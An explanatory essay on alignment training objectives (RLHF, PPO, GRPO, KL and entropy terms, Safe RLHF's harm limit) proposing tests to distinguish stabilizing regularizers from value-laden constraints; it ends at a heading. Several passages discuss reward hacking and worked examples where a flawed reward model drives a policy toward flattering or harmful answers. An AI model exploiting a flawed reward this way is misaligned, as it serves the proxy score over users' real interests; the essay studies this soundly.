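# Telling Stabilizing Regularizers Apart from Value-Laden Constraints in Alignment Training

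## The terms in an alignment training objective

Alignment training is the stage at which developers adjust a language model that already writes fluent text so that it behaves the way they want. Most of this work consists of maximizing a score. Developers combine the score with penalties, bonuses, limits and other settings, and practitioners tend to call nearly all of these regularizers. Some only keep the optimization from breaking down. Others, such as a ceiling on harmful answers, reflect a judgment about how the model should behave, and a few do both. Engineers change these settings all the time, usually for speed or stability, and a change that looks purely technical can alter how the finished model treats its users.

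### From pretrained model to policy

A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model generates a sequence one token at a time, so the RLHF Book's *Definitions* writes the probability of the sequence as a product of next-token probabilities. Pretraining fits the model's weights to a very large body of text. The pretrained model predicts text well but does not necessarily follow instructions.

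Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned OpenAI's pretrained GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT in three further steps, now the textbook outline of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT): contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and the team trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Its loss on a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$ is

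$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function. A gap of 2 between two rewards therefore amounts to a prediction that a contractor will prefer the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In this step the model goes by the name of policy.

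The reward model supplies a proxy reward, which only roughly approximates the true reward, meaning what the designers want. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels were not in the training data with about 70% accuracy. Optimizing hard enough for the proxy reward can produce answers that score high but that nobody would want, which is usually called reward hacking.

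For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so no reward model is necessary. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe, kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar setup for the reasoning model R1-Zero, which was rewarded for correct answers, checked by matching final answers in mathematics and running test cases on code, and, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning inside designated tags. The developers did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking in large-scale training.

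A verifiable reward is still a proxy, though. R1-Zero got its answers right while mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning, which a check of the answers would not catch. No program can check in general whether an answer is helpful or harmless, so the developers went back to reward models for those qualities when training the full R1 model. They used these models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second reinforcement learning stage because they had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

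### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(P) = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i .$$

Suppose a model must complete a sentence about a mechanic with either "he" or "she". If it gives the two words 50/50 probabilities, the entropy of its choice is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. At 90/10 the entropy is 0.47 bits, and at 100/0 it is zero. Ouyang and colleagues used sentence pairs of this kind to measure bias, taking high entropy as a sign that the model had no preference. Other work in the field uses entropy to make a learning algorithm try more things. The formula is the same in both uses, so we can't tell from the formula alone whether a term that contains it expresses a value.

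Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

A KL divergence means little unless one knows which distributions were compared and in which order. If the policy splits its probability 90/10 between two answers and the model it started from splits it 50/50, the divergence from policy to starting model is 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2, or 0.53 bits. In the reverse order, it is 0.74 bits. The usual penalty in RLHF puts the policy first, and Lambert points out in *Regularization*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, that this order heavily penalizes answers the policy favors and the other model rarely gives. For example, with the policy at 50/50 and the other model at 99/1, the divergence is 2.33 bits.

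Training code estimates the divergence because summing over every possible answer is infeasible. It samples answers from the policy, computes each answer's log-probability under both models, and averages the differences. The code uses natural logarithms, so its values are 0.69 times the figures above.

### Policy gradients, PPO and GRPO

Policy-gradient training rests on a quantity called the advantage, written $A$: how much better an answer scored than expected. The algorithm samples answers and moves the weights along

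$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,A\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights θ. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less so.

Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so engineers would like to take several update steps on each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) observed in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that doing this naively often produces destructively large updates. Their remedy, PPO, computes the ratio ρ between the probability of an action (for a language model, a token) under the current policy and its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the snapshot that generated the batch. It then clips this ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, once a good token has become 20% more likely than it was in the snapshot, making it even more likely does not increase the objective.

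"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compares versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. With no limit on updates, the average score was −0.39, worse than random because one task went very badly. Clipping at 0.2 raised the average to 0.82. Replacing clipping with a KL penalty toward the policy from before the update gave averages between 0.62 and 0.74, depending on the penalty's setting.

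PPO also trains a second network, the value function, to estimate the expected reward, and uses that estimate to compute the advantage. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't use a value network. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and sets each answer's advantage to its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 answers out of 16 are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the correct answers get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from that question.

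PPO-based RLHF and GRPO apply the KL penalty to the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy's starting point, in different places. PPO-based RLHF subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token, so it affects the advantage. GRPO puts it directly in the loss, so the advantage reflects only the reward. In both, the reference model is separate from the snapshot. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes this distinction explicit when defining its objective. Its snapshot trails the policy closely, while its reference model stays fixed at the starting point.

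### One objective with all its parts

An objective with every common part in place looks like this:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + c\,H(\pi_\theta) - \tfrac{w}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le d, \qquad \text{stopping after } T \text{ steps.}$$

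The proxy reward enters through $A$ and gives training its direction. Clipping with range ε limits how far the policy moves from the snapshot. Such limits on the size of one update are generally called trust regions. The KL penalty, with coefficient β, holds the policy near the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$; Ouyang and colleagues added it to reduce over-optimization of the reward model. The entropy bonus, with coefficient $c$, rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out, which Schulman and colleagues say is meant to encourage exploration. Weight decay, with strength $w$, pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step. The formula shows it as a penalty, but optimizers often shrink the weights directly. The stopping rule determines which checkpoint from the training run becomes the final model.

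The cost constraint needs a second score, $C$, for harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately and trained one model on each set of judgments. They then maximized helpfulness while keeping average harm under a limit $d$. The weight on harm, called the Lagrange multiplier, rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is below it.

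| Term | Where it enters | Published settings |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Reward | *Tulu 3*: 10 if correct, 0 otherwise |
| KL penalty to the reference model | Reward (PPO) or loss (GRPO) | Ouyang and colleagues: β = 0.02; *DeepSeek-R1*: β = 0.001 |
| Update clipping | Loss | Ouyang and colleagues: ε = 0.2; *DeepSeek-R1*: ε = 10 |
| Entropy bonus | Loss | Schulman and colleagues: none in the robot comparison |
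| Weight decay | Optimizer | Dai and colleagues: 0 in the first round, then 0.01 |
| Stopping rule | Schedule | *Tulu 3*, smallest model: test every 100 steps, keep the checkpoint best at mathematics and instruction following |
| Cost constraint | Loss, through the multiplier | Dai and colleagues: average cost at most 0 in the first round, then at most −3 (negative means harmless) |

### Which parts could an engineer swap?

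Gradient clipping is routinely used to keep neural network training stable. When the gradient for one step is unusually large, the optimizer scales it down so that a single odd batch cannot change the weights too much. (This is separate from PPO's clipping of probability ratios.) If an engineer replaced gradient clipping with a lower learning rate and training ran just as well, nobody who cares about the model's behavior would have reason to object. People would object if the engineer replaced the limit on harmful answers with something that trained just as smoothly but let twice as many harmful answers through, because the limit was there to control the answers. Gradient clipping is therefore a stabilizer, and the limit on harmful answers is a value-laden constraint. For every other part of the objective, we can ask whether an engineer could replace it freely or whether it decides how the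 model behaves.

*DeepSeek-R1* includes both a stabilizing term and a value-laden one. The developers tuned the clip ratio because too low a value cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while too high a value risked instability. They also added a reward for the share of words in the model's reasoning that belong to the target language. This reward slightly lowered performance, which would be a reason to remove it if only benchmark scores mattered, but they kept it because people find the result more readable.

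A term can be necessary for a training run without being value-laden. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) included a GRPO baseline with a KL penalty to the snapshot, and without the penalty GRPO collapsed when rewards were sparse. The paper's alternative algorithm needed no such penalty because its objective already kept the policy from drifting too far from its data. The penalty was therefore replaceable, much as clipping and KL penalties could replace each other on the robot tasks with some loss in score.

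Other terms are harder to classify. In *Lecture 10* of his 2026 course on post-training, Lambert describes most regularizers other than the KL penalty as "scaffolding", added to steady one setup and dropped in the next generation of models. That seems right for many of them, but one of his examples seems to do more than steady training. It is a term from InstructGPT that mixes ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning updates. Ouyang and colleagues added it because RLHF had made the model worse at tasks such as reading comprehension and translation. Training without it might be stable and still produce a model with different abilities.

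It is hard to tell from the code which terms are stabilizing regularizers and which are value-laden constraints. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a library that implements GRPO, reproduces the DeepSeek-R1 settings with the KL coefficient (`beta=0.001`) and the clip ratio (`epsilon=10.0`) on neighboring lines, where they appear to be the same kind of setting. Hugging Face sets β to zero by default, so anyone who runs GRPO without changing it trains with no KL penalty to the reference model, even if no one has considered what the penalty was for.

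## Tests for sorting a training term

To sort the terms, we need to look beyond the code to the mathematics of the objective, the reasons people chose a setting, and comparisons between trained models. The five tests below are ordered from least to most effort. The first two can be done on paper, the next two require talking to whoever wrote the recipe, and the last requires at least one more training run. A term passes a test if the result is what we would expect of a pure stabilizer. All five tests can mislead, mostly because real networks train for a limited time and many different policies can earn the same reward.

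### Optimum: does the term change which policy is best?

Imagine that training ran forever and the optimizer made no mistakes. A pure stabilizer would make no difference to where such a run ended.

A reward baseline passes this test. The baseline is a number $b$, such as the average reward on a question, which the algorithm subtracts from every reward before computing the update. (GRPO's group mean is an estimate of that average.) As long as $b$ does not depend on the answer, the subtraction changes the average update by

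$$-b\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = -b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = -b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

because probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. Only the noise changes. If every answer earns either 100 or 101 points, training without a baseline pushes up whatever answer it happens to sample, and the one-point difference emerges only after averaging over many samples. With a baseline of 100.5, good answers go up and bad ones go down right away. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, note that a baseline can reduce variance in this way without changing the maximizer. GRPO's other adjustment, dividing by the group's standard deviation, is less innocent. It gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, which can change the best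 policy if doing better on one question means doing worse on another.

Reward shaping is easier to get wrong. The designer rewards the agent for intermediate progress so that it reaches a distant goal sooner. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle on a path with four positions, where each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every step toward the goal and deducts nothing extra for steps away from it, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. The bicycle can repeat this pair of steps forever, gaining 1 point each time, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

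Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state $s$ a potential Φ(s) and pays the difference for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the discount factor γ is the weight on a reward that arrives one step later. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the path (and γ = 1), the bicycle gains 3 points for a step forward and loses 3 for a step back. Going back and forth then costs 2 points, exactly as it did before the shaping.

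The proof is short. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest expected total reward the agent can get after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for $R$, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the expectation, gives the Bellman equation for the shaped reward $R+F$, with $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$ as its solution. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, the ranking of actions does not change. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, which matters more in practice because no real run reaches the optimum. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

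For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. With γ = 1, the bonuses over a whole answer add up to the potential of the finished state minus the potential of the prompt, so the shaping is harmless only if all finished answers have the same potential. If the designer assigns a higher potential to longer finished answers, the bonus rewards length.

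A constant entropy bonus fails the optimum test. Geist and colleagues built a general theory of decision processes in which the agent pays a cost Ω, which depends on its distribution over actions, at every state. As they put it, "Regularization changes the optimal policy." When Ω is negative entropy times a coefficient $c$, and there is only one choice to make, the best policy is

$$\pi(y)\propto \exp\big(r(y)/c\big).$$

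Suppose one answer gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0. At $c=0.5$, the best policy still gives the worse answer 12% of the time, no matter how long training runs, compared with 1.8% at $c=0.25$.

Geist and colleagues also bounded the damage. If Ω always lies between $L$ and $U$, the policy that is best with the regularizer loses at most

$$\frac{U-L}{1-\gamma}$$

of the original reward. For an entropy bonus over $n$ actions, $U-L$ equals $c\ln n$. In the two-answer example (where γ = 0) the bound is 0.35 at $c=0.5$, while the actual loss is 0.12. Halving $c$ halves the bound but cuts the actual loss to less than a sixth. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this is the general pattern: up to polynomial factors, the loss shrinks like $e^{-\Delta/c}$, with an exponent Δ that depends on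 the problem.

This offers little reassurance about long answers. For an answer of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, with $c=0.01$ and no discounting, the same bounding argument gives a worst-case loss of 0.01 × 11.5 × 1,000, or about 115 points, while a correct answer may earn only 1. The actual loss could be tiny, but someone would have to measure it.

A KL penalty to the previous policy passes this test because the penalty falls to zero once the policy stops changing. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017) proved in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* that the exact version of TRPO, the trust-region method that preceded PPO, converges to the optimal policy.

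The optimum test can be too lenient because training runs are finite. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates are higher by Φ. Shaping therefore biases the starting point in a direction the designer chose, and a run that stops early may still show that bias. The test can also be too strict, because it counts changes to the optimum that are too small to matter. At $c=0.05$, the entropy bonus in the two-answer example makes the worse answer appear about twice in a billion tries.

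### Fading: can the coefficient go to zero by the end?

Some terms matter only while the policy is still finding its way. If engineers can lower the coefficient to zero over the run and lose nothing, the term was probably scaffolding. An entropy bonus meant for exploration passes, at least where one answer is clearly best, because the loss vanishes along with the coefficient. The limit on average harm in *Safe RLHF* fails. If the price on harm went to zero for the last stretch of training, the policy would spend that stretch maximizing helpfulness alone. (The Lagrange multiplier can fall to zero by itself, but a schedule that forces it there also keeps it from rising again when harm does.)

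The phrase "lose nothing" is a problem when different policies earn the same reward. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a model completing a sentence about a mechanic, "he" and "she" are rewarded equally. With any coefficient above zero, however small, an entropy bonus makes 50/50 the best policy, and a KL penalty to a reference model that splits 90/10 makes 90/10 the best policy. If the optimizer keeps up with the schedule as the coefficient fades to zero, the first run ends at 50/50 and the second at 90/10. Both earn the maximum reward, so the reward curve would not show the difference.

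Müller and Cayci proved a general version of this. As the coefficient goes to zero, the solution approaches one particular optimal policy, which in a single choice like this one is the optimal policy closest to the reference. They also found that, in their idealized setting, natural policy gradient converges even without a penalty to the same policy that a fading penalty toward its starting point would produce. This method measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change. One should therefore judge a fading experiment by the model's behavior, including aspects of it that don't affect the reward.

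### Substitution: would another stabilizer do?

The imagined swap used for gradient clipping can test any other term too. A term passes if nobody has grounds to object to the resulting behavior. Limits on the size of one update usually pass. Neu and colleagues compared a method that enforces such a limit as a hard constraint with one that subtracts a penalty, and found that the two differ only in learning rate.

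A KL penalty to a reference model can fail this test even when its replacement looks almost identical on paper. An entropy bonus is, up to a constant, a KL penalty to the uniform distribution. Both terms keep the policy from collapsing onto a single answer. But the best policy under the KL penalty is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big),$$

so the reference model's habits survive wherever the reward is silent. Say that two answers get the same proxy reward because the reward model overlooks that one of them is abusive, and that the reference model would choose the abusive one 0.1% of the time. With the KL penalty, the best policy also chooses it 0.1% of the time. With the entropy bonus, the figure is 50%. A team that cared only about smooth training might be happy with the swap, but its users would not be.

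Two terms can also have the same effect now and different effects later. In Müller and Cayci's idealized setting, running the natural policy gradient for time $t$ with no penalty gives exactly the policy that a KL penalty to the starting point would favor at β = 1/t. An engineer could therefore drop the penalty, stop at t = 1/β and get the same model. But if a colleague later doubles the length of the run to raise a benchmark score, the effect is the same as halving β. With the penalty in place, the longer run would not have changed a model that had already converged. So the substitution may make the model's behavior depend on a setting that people routinely change for other reasons.

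### Tuning: how did people choose the coefficient?

The developers of DeepSeek-R1 tuned the clip ratio by watching for lost gradients and instability, as one would tune a stabilizer. The *Safe RLHF* team could not have chosen their limit on average harm from a loss curve, because someone has to decide how much harm to accept in exchange for how much helpfulness.

Philosophers of science have studied this sort of decision for decades under the name of inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that, because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a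 batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) extended the argument from accepting hypotheses to earlier choices of method. In a study of whether a chemical causes cancer in rats, for example, a strict level of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but more missed cancers, and a lax level does the opposite. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both errors. Even the raw data can involve such choices. *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, a later chapter by Douglas, describes liver slides from a 1978 study of rats exposed to dioxin. Three groups re-examined the slides over the next fourteen years and arrived at different cancer rates. One re-evaluation, sponsored by industry, helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine. Douglas also points out that institutions weigh the two errors differently.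 Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

A limit on harmful answers has the same structure. Tightening it tends to make the model refuse more harmless requests, and loosening it lets more harmful answers through. A more accurate harm model could reduce both errors, but a team still has to choose a limit for the one it has.

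Rudner's critics objected that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can leave the decision to others. He replied that reporting a probability already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. This may not fully answer them, but model developers can't leave the decision to others in this way, because a trained model reflects one setting of each coefficient. They could release several versions and let customers choose, though they would still have to decide which versions to offer.

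The tuning test's weakness is that it only uncovers people's reasons, which may have little to do with a term's effects. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) sorts design choices in machine learning into intentional ones, made with an understanding of their impact; conventional ones, made out of convenience or for lack of alternatives; and arbitrary ones, such as a random seed, whose effect becomes clear only after training. Many coefficients are conventional. Douglas noticed that significance levels are too, since researchers usually take them from the tradition of their field or from their statistics software. A team that trains with Hugging Face's default of β = 0 has settled how freely the policy may move away from the reference model without making any judgment about errors. If nobody can explain where a number came from, the test is inconclusive, and it would be a mistake to count the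 term as a stabilizer.

A setting that looks purely technical can also reflect a value judgment. Suppose a team tries five learning rates, all of them stable, and keeps the one whose model gives the fewest harmful answers. That choice rests on a judgment about harm, and a colleague who later changes the learning rate for speed will probably not know that.

### Removal: which behaviors change when the term goes?

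The last test is to train with and without the term and compare the two models. A baseline passes, given enough samples, because training without it is noisier and slower but moves toward the same result. A shaping bonus fails if it has the wrong form. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained a simulated bicycle in 1998 and rewarded it for driving toward the goal without punishing it for driving away. It drove around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters, which would have earned nothing without the bonus.

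The results of removing a term can be hard to interpret, even though removal seems like the most decisive test because it measures behavior directly. The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization*, for example, collapsed without its KL penalty to the snapshot. A collapsed model behaves differently in every respect, so its behavior can't show whether the penalty expressed a value. To find out, one has to replace the penalty with another stabilizer and see whether the behavior still differs.

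Removing one term at a time can hide the effects of terms that overlap. For example, a low learning rate and a KL penalty may each be enough to keep a policy near its starting point. An engineer who removes each one separately sees no change, wrongly concludes that neither matters, and drops both.

Small tests can also miss rare behaviors. If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, a test of 300 answers has about a 5% chance of containing no harmful ones. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is 97%. Finding no change on a small test set is therefore weak evidence that a term was irrelevant to safety.

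### The objection that no term is neutral

Sorting terms this way assumes that some are merely technical. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that learning algorithms used in the real world cannot be free of values, even in principle. Any finite body of data fits many conclusions, so a learner needs assumptions that do not come from the data. Johnson counts the parameters and constraints of machine learning programs among these assumptions. She doubts that they can be chosen on grounds that concern only truth and knowledge, such as accuracy or simplicity. One of her examples is a sleeping drug whose trials treated the male metabolism as the standard, which simplified the research but led women to take doses that were too high.

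*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) argues similarly, from an engineering perspective, that technical choices are value-laden because they tend to promote characteristics people find desirable, such as frugal use of resources. On this view, even gradient clipping reflects a preference for training that is reliable and uses few resources.

Müller and Cayci's result gives the objection some mathematical support. If an optimizer picks one of many equally rewarded policies even without a penalty, engineers have no neutral default.

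Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, agrees that judgments which are not purely epistemic inevitably enter the design of learning algorithms, if only because designers want algorithms that are computationally efficient and mathematically convenient. But he distinguishes several meanings of "value-laden", drawing on a taxonomy by the philosopher Zina Ward. In the causal sense, a choice is value-laden if values helped to bring it about or if it affects something people value. Practically every choice in applied machine learning is value-laden in this sense, so the sense doesn't help distinguish them. Sterkenburg looks instead at reasons, both those that motivated the designer and those that would justify the choice. Choices do differ in their reasons, and a designer can have good epistemic reasons for one even if the project as a whole serves a commercial or political purpose.

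Douglas takes a compatible position. She doesn't think the line between epistemic and other values is sharp enough to separate legitimate uses of values from illegitimate ones, but she keeps the distinction as a reminder of "which goals the values primarily serve within a particular context."

The reply seems good enough for sorting training terms. Gradient clipping can count as a stabilizer without being free of values, as long as people use it in the recipe at hand to make optimization work and would accept any replacement that worked as well. Reasons alone aren't enough to classify a term, though, because a designer may have purely technical reasons for a choice that changes how the model treats people. So three of the five tests are about effects, and a classification holds for only one recipe. For example, the same entropy bonus may only encourage exploration when a single answer is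 correct, but may determine which pronoun the model uses when the reward doesn't favor any pronoun.

### Three classes

A term counts as a *stabilizer* mainly because people would accept an equally good replacement for it, so the substitution test matters more than the optimum test. The entropy bonus at $c=0.05$ changes the optimum, but it can still be a stabilizer where one answer is clearly better. Baselines, gradient clipping and most limits on update size are also stabilizers.

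A *value-laden constraint* expresses a judgment about which behavior is acceptable or preferable. Clear examples are the limit on harm in *Safe RLHF* and DeepSeek-R1's reward for reasoning in the target language. Training might well run more smoothly without such a term, but that isn't a reason to remove it.

A *dual-role term* stabilizes training and also shapes the resulting behavior. A term is dual-role if removing it makes training worse and the behavior still differs after another stabilizer has repaired the training. The KL penalty to a reference model is often a dual-role term. An engineer who lowers its coefficient, β, because training is too slow also lets the model move further from the reference model on answers that the reward model scores wrongly, and the loss curve will show only the gain in speed.

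## KL penalties to the previous policy and to a reference model

Two different terms in alignment training are called KL penalties. One keeps the policy close to its latest snapshot, and the other keeps it close to the frozen reference model. The formulas look almost the same, but only the penalty to the reference model changes which policy is best.

The two penalties are easy to confuse in the literature. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) defines a trust-region penalty as a divergence from a fixed reference policy but gives the previous policy as a typical choice, although that policy changes with every batch. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the penalty to the reference model "the trust region of RLHF." *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) distinguishes the two and notes that the reference in alignment practice is almost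 always the initial supervised fine-tuned model.

The KL penalty to the reference model is a poor trust region if a trust region is a limit on a single update. The policy and the reference model are identical at the start of training, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero and do nothing to discourage a destructive first step.

### Limiting a single step

TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, chooses each update by solving

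$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[\rho A]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]\le\delta .$$

TRPO's KL divergence takes the snapshot of the previous policy as its first argument, the reverse of the usual order in the penalty to the reference model. According to Schulman and colleagues, the theory behind TRPO suggests a penalty, but TRPO uses a hard limit because no single coefficient works well across different problems, or even throughout one run. PPO's clipping takes less computation and constrains the policy more loosely. *OR Else* (2026) points out that clipping does not by itself impose TRPO's limit. Because all tokens share the same weights, an update made for one token can still push another token's probability ratio well outside the clipping range.

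Limiting the size of each step doesn't limit total drift, even if the limit is perfectly enforced. Suppose a policy picks a number from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. The KL divergence between two such policies is half the squared distance between their means, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms, used from here on). If each update moves the mean by 0.1, the divergence per step is 0.1²/2 = 0.005. After 1,000 steps in the same direction, the step penalties add up to only 5, but the mean has moved by 100 and the divergence from the starting point is 100²/2 = 5,000.

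If the 1,000 steps in this example went left or right at random, the expected divergence from the start would be only 5. So a step limit works well against noise, which mostly cancels, but offers almost no protection against a steady push in one direction, such as a consistent error in the reward model.

*Generalized Munchausen Reinforcement Learning using Tsallis KL Divergence* (2023) explains that when a policy repeatedly maximizes value minus a KL penalty to the previous policy, it ends up following the average of all its past value estimates. A single bad estimate therefore has little influence, but if the reward model overrates flattery every time, the average will overrate it too.

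### What the penalty to the reference model converges to

Take one prompt, and let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y. The objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} .$$

Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta\ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums merge into one:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}} .$$

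The denominator would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1. Call its sum $Z$ and divide by it to get

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Replacing the denominator with $Z\pi^*(y)$ gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term β ln Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the unique optimal policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives the same identity and describes π* as the reference model exponentially tilted toward reward. Other regularizers also shift the optimal solution. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) covers a wide class of them, including divergences from a reference distribution,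 and treats the shift as a bias that the designer has to measure.

To see how much β matters, suppose the reference model gives a plain answer with probability 0.60, a flattering one with probability 0.39 and a harmful one with probability 0.01. A flawed reward model scores them 1, 2 and 3. At β = 1, the weights are 0.60e = 1.63, 0.39e² = 2.88 and 0.01e³ = 0.20, which add up to 4.71. The harmful answer's share is therefore about 4%.

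| | Plain | Flattering | Harmful | Divergence from reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.0% | 0 |
| β = 1 | 34.6% | 61.1% | 4.3% | 0.15 nats |
| β = 0.5 | 14.9% | 71.5% | 13.6% | 0.58 nats |
| β = 0.1 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 4.59 nats |

The harmful answer overtakes the flattering one when β falls below 1/ln 39, or about 0.27. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 roughly triples the harmful share, and halving it again to 0.25 brings the share to 58%. An engineer who found the result at 0.5 tolerable would have little warning of the increase at 0.25.

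A safer reference model helps a lot at high β and much less at low β. If the reference model gave the harmful answer one time in 10,000 instead of one in 100, and a plain answer otherwise, the harmful share would be 0.16% at β = 0.5 but still 85% at β = 0.1.

The formula also shows that the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, because the constant cancels in $Z$, but multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10. *Tulu 3* gives a reward of 10 points for a correct answer, so it needs ten times the β of a recipe that gives 1 point to constrain the policy equally.

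If the penalty instead uses the previous policy, with a coefficient of 10, and each update finds the exact optimum, then every update multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/10}$ and rescales. After $k$ updates from the same starting point, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{kr/10}$. The harmful share is 4.3% after 10 updates, 13.6% after 20 and 99.8% after 100. These numbers match the table because the length of the run again stands in for 1/β. No single update moves the policy by more than about 0.0015 nats, but the objective doesn't limit the total movement across updates.

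The same thing happens with newer methods that have a KL-regularized optimum but no frozen reference. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, measures the divergence from the policy that generated the samples a few updates ago. The best policy is again a tilted version of the comparison policy, but the comparison policy changes during training.

Real runs don't reach π*, though they can get close. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a small version of GPT-2 to continue excerpts from books, with a reward from a sentiment classifier. Because they knew the reward function, they could estimate the optimal policy's reward by sampling from the original model and reweighting the samples. After 2 million training continuations, there was still a significant gap between the trained policy and the optimum, but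 longer training largely closed it. So even with the penalty, the length of a run affects behavior until the run converges.

### The reference model as a prior

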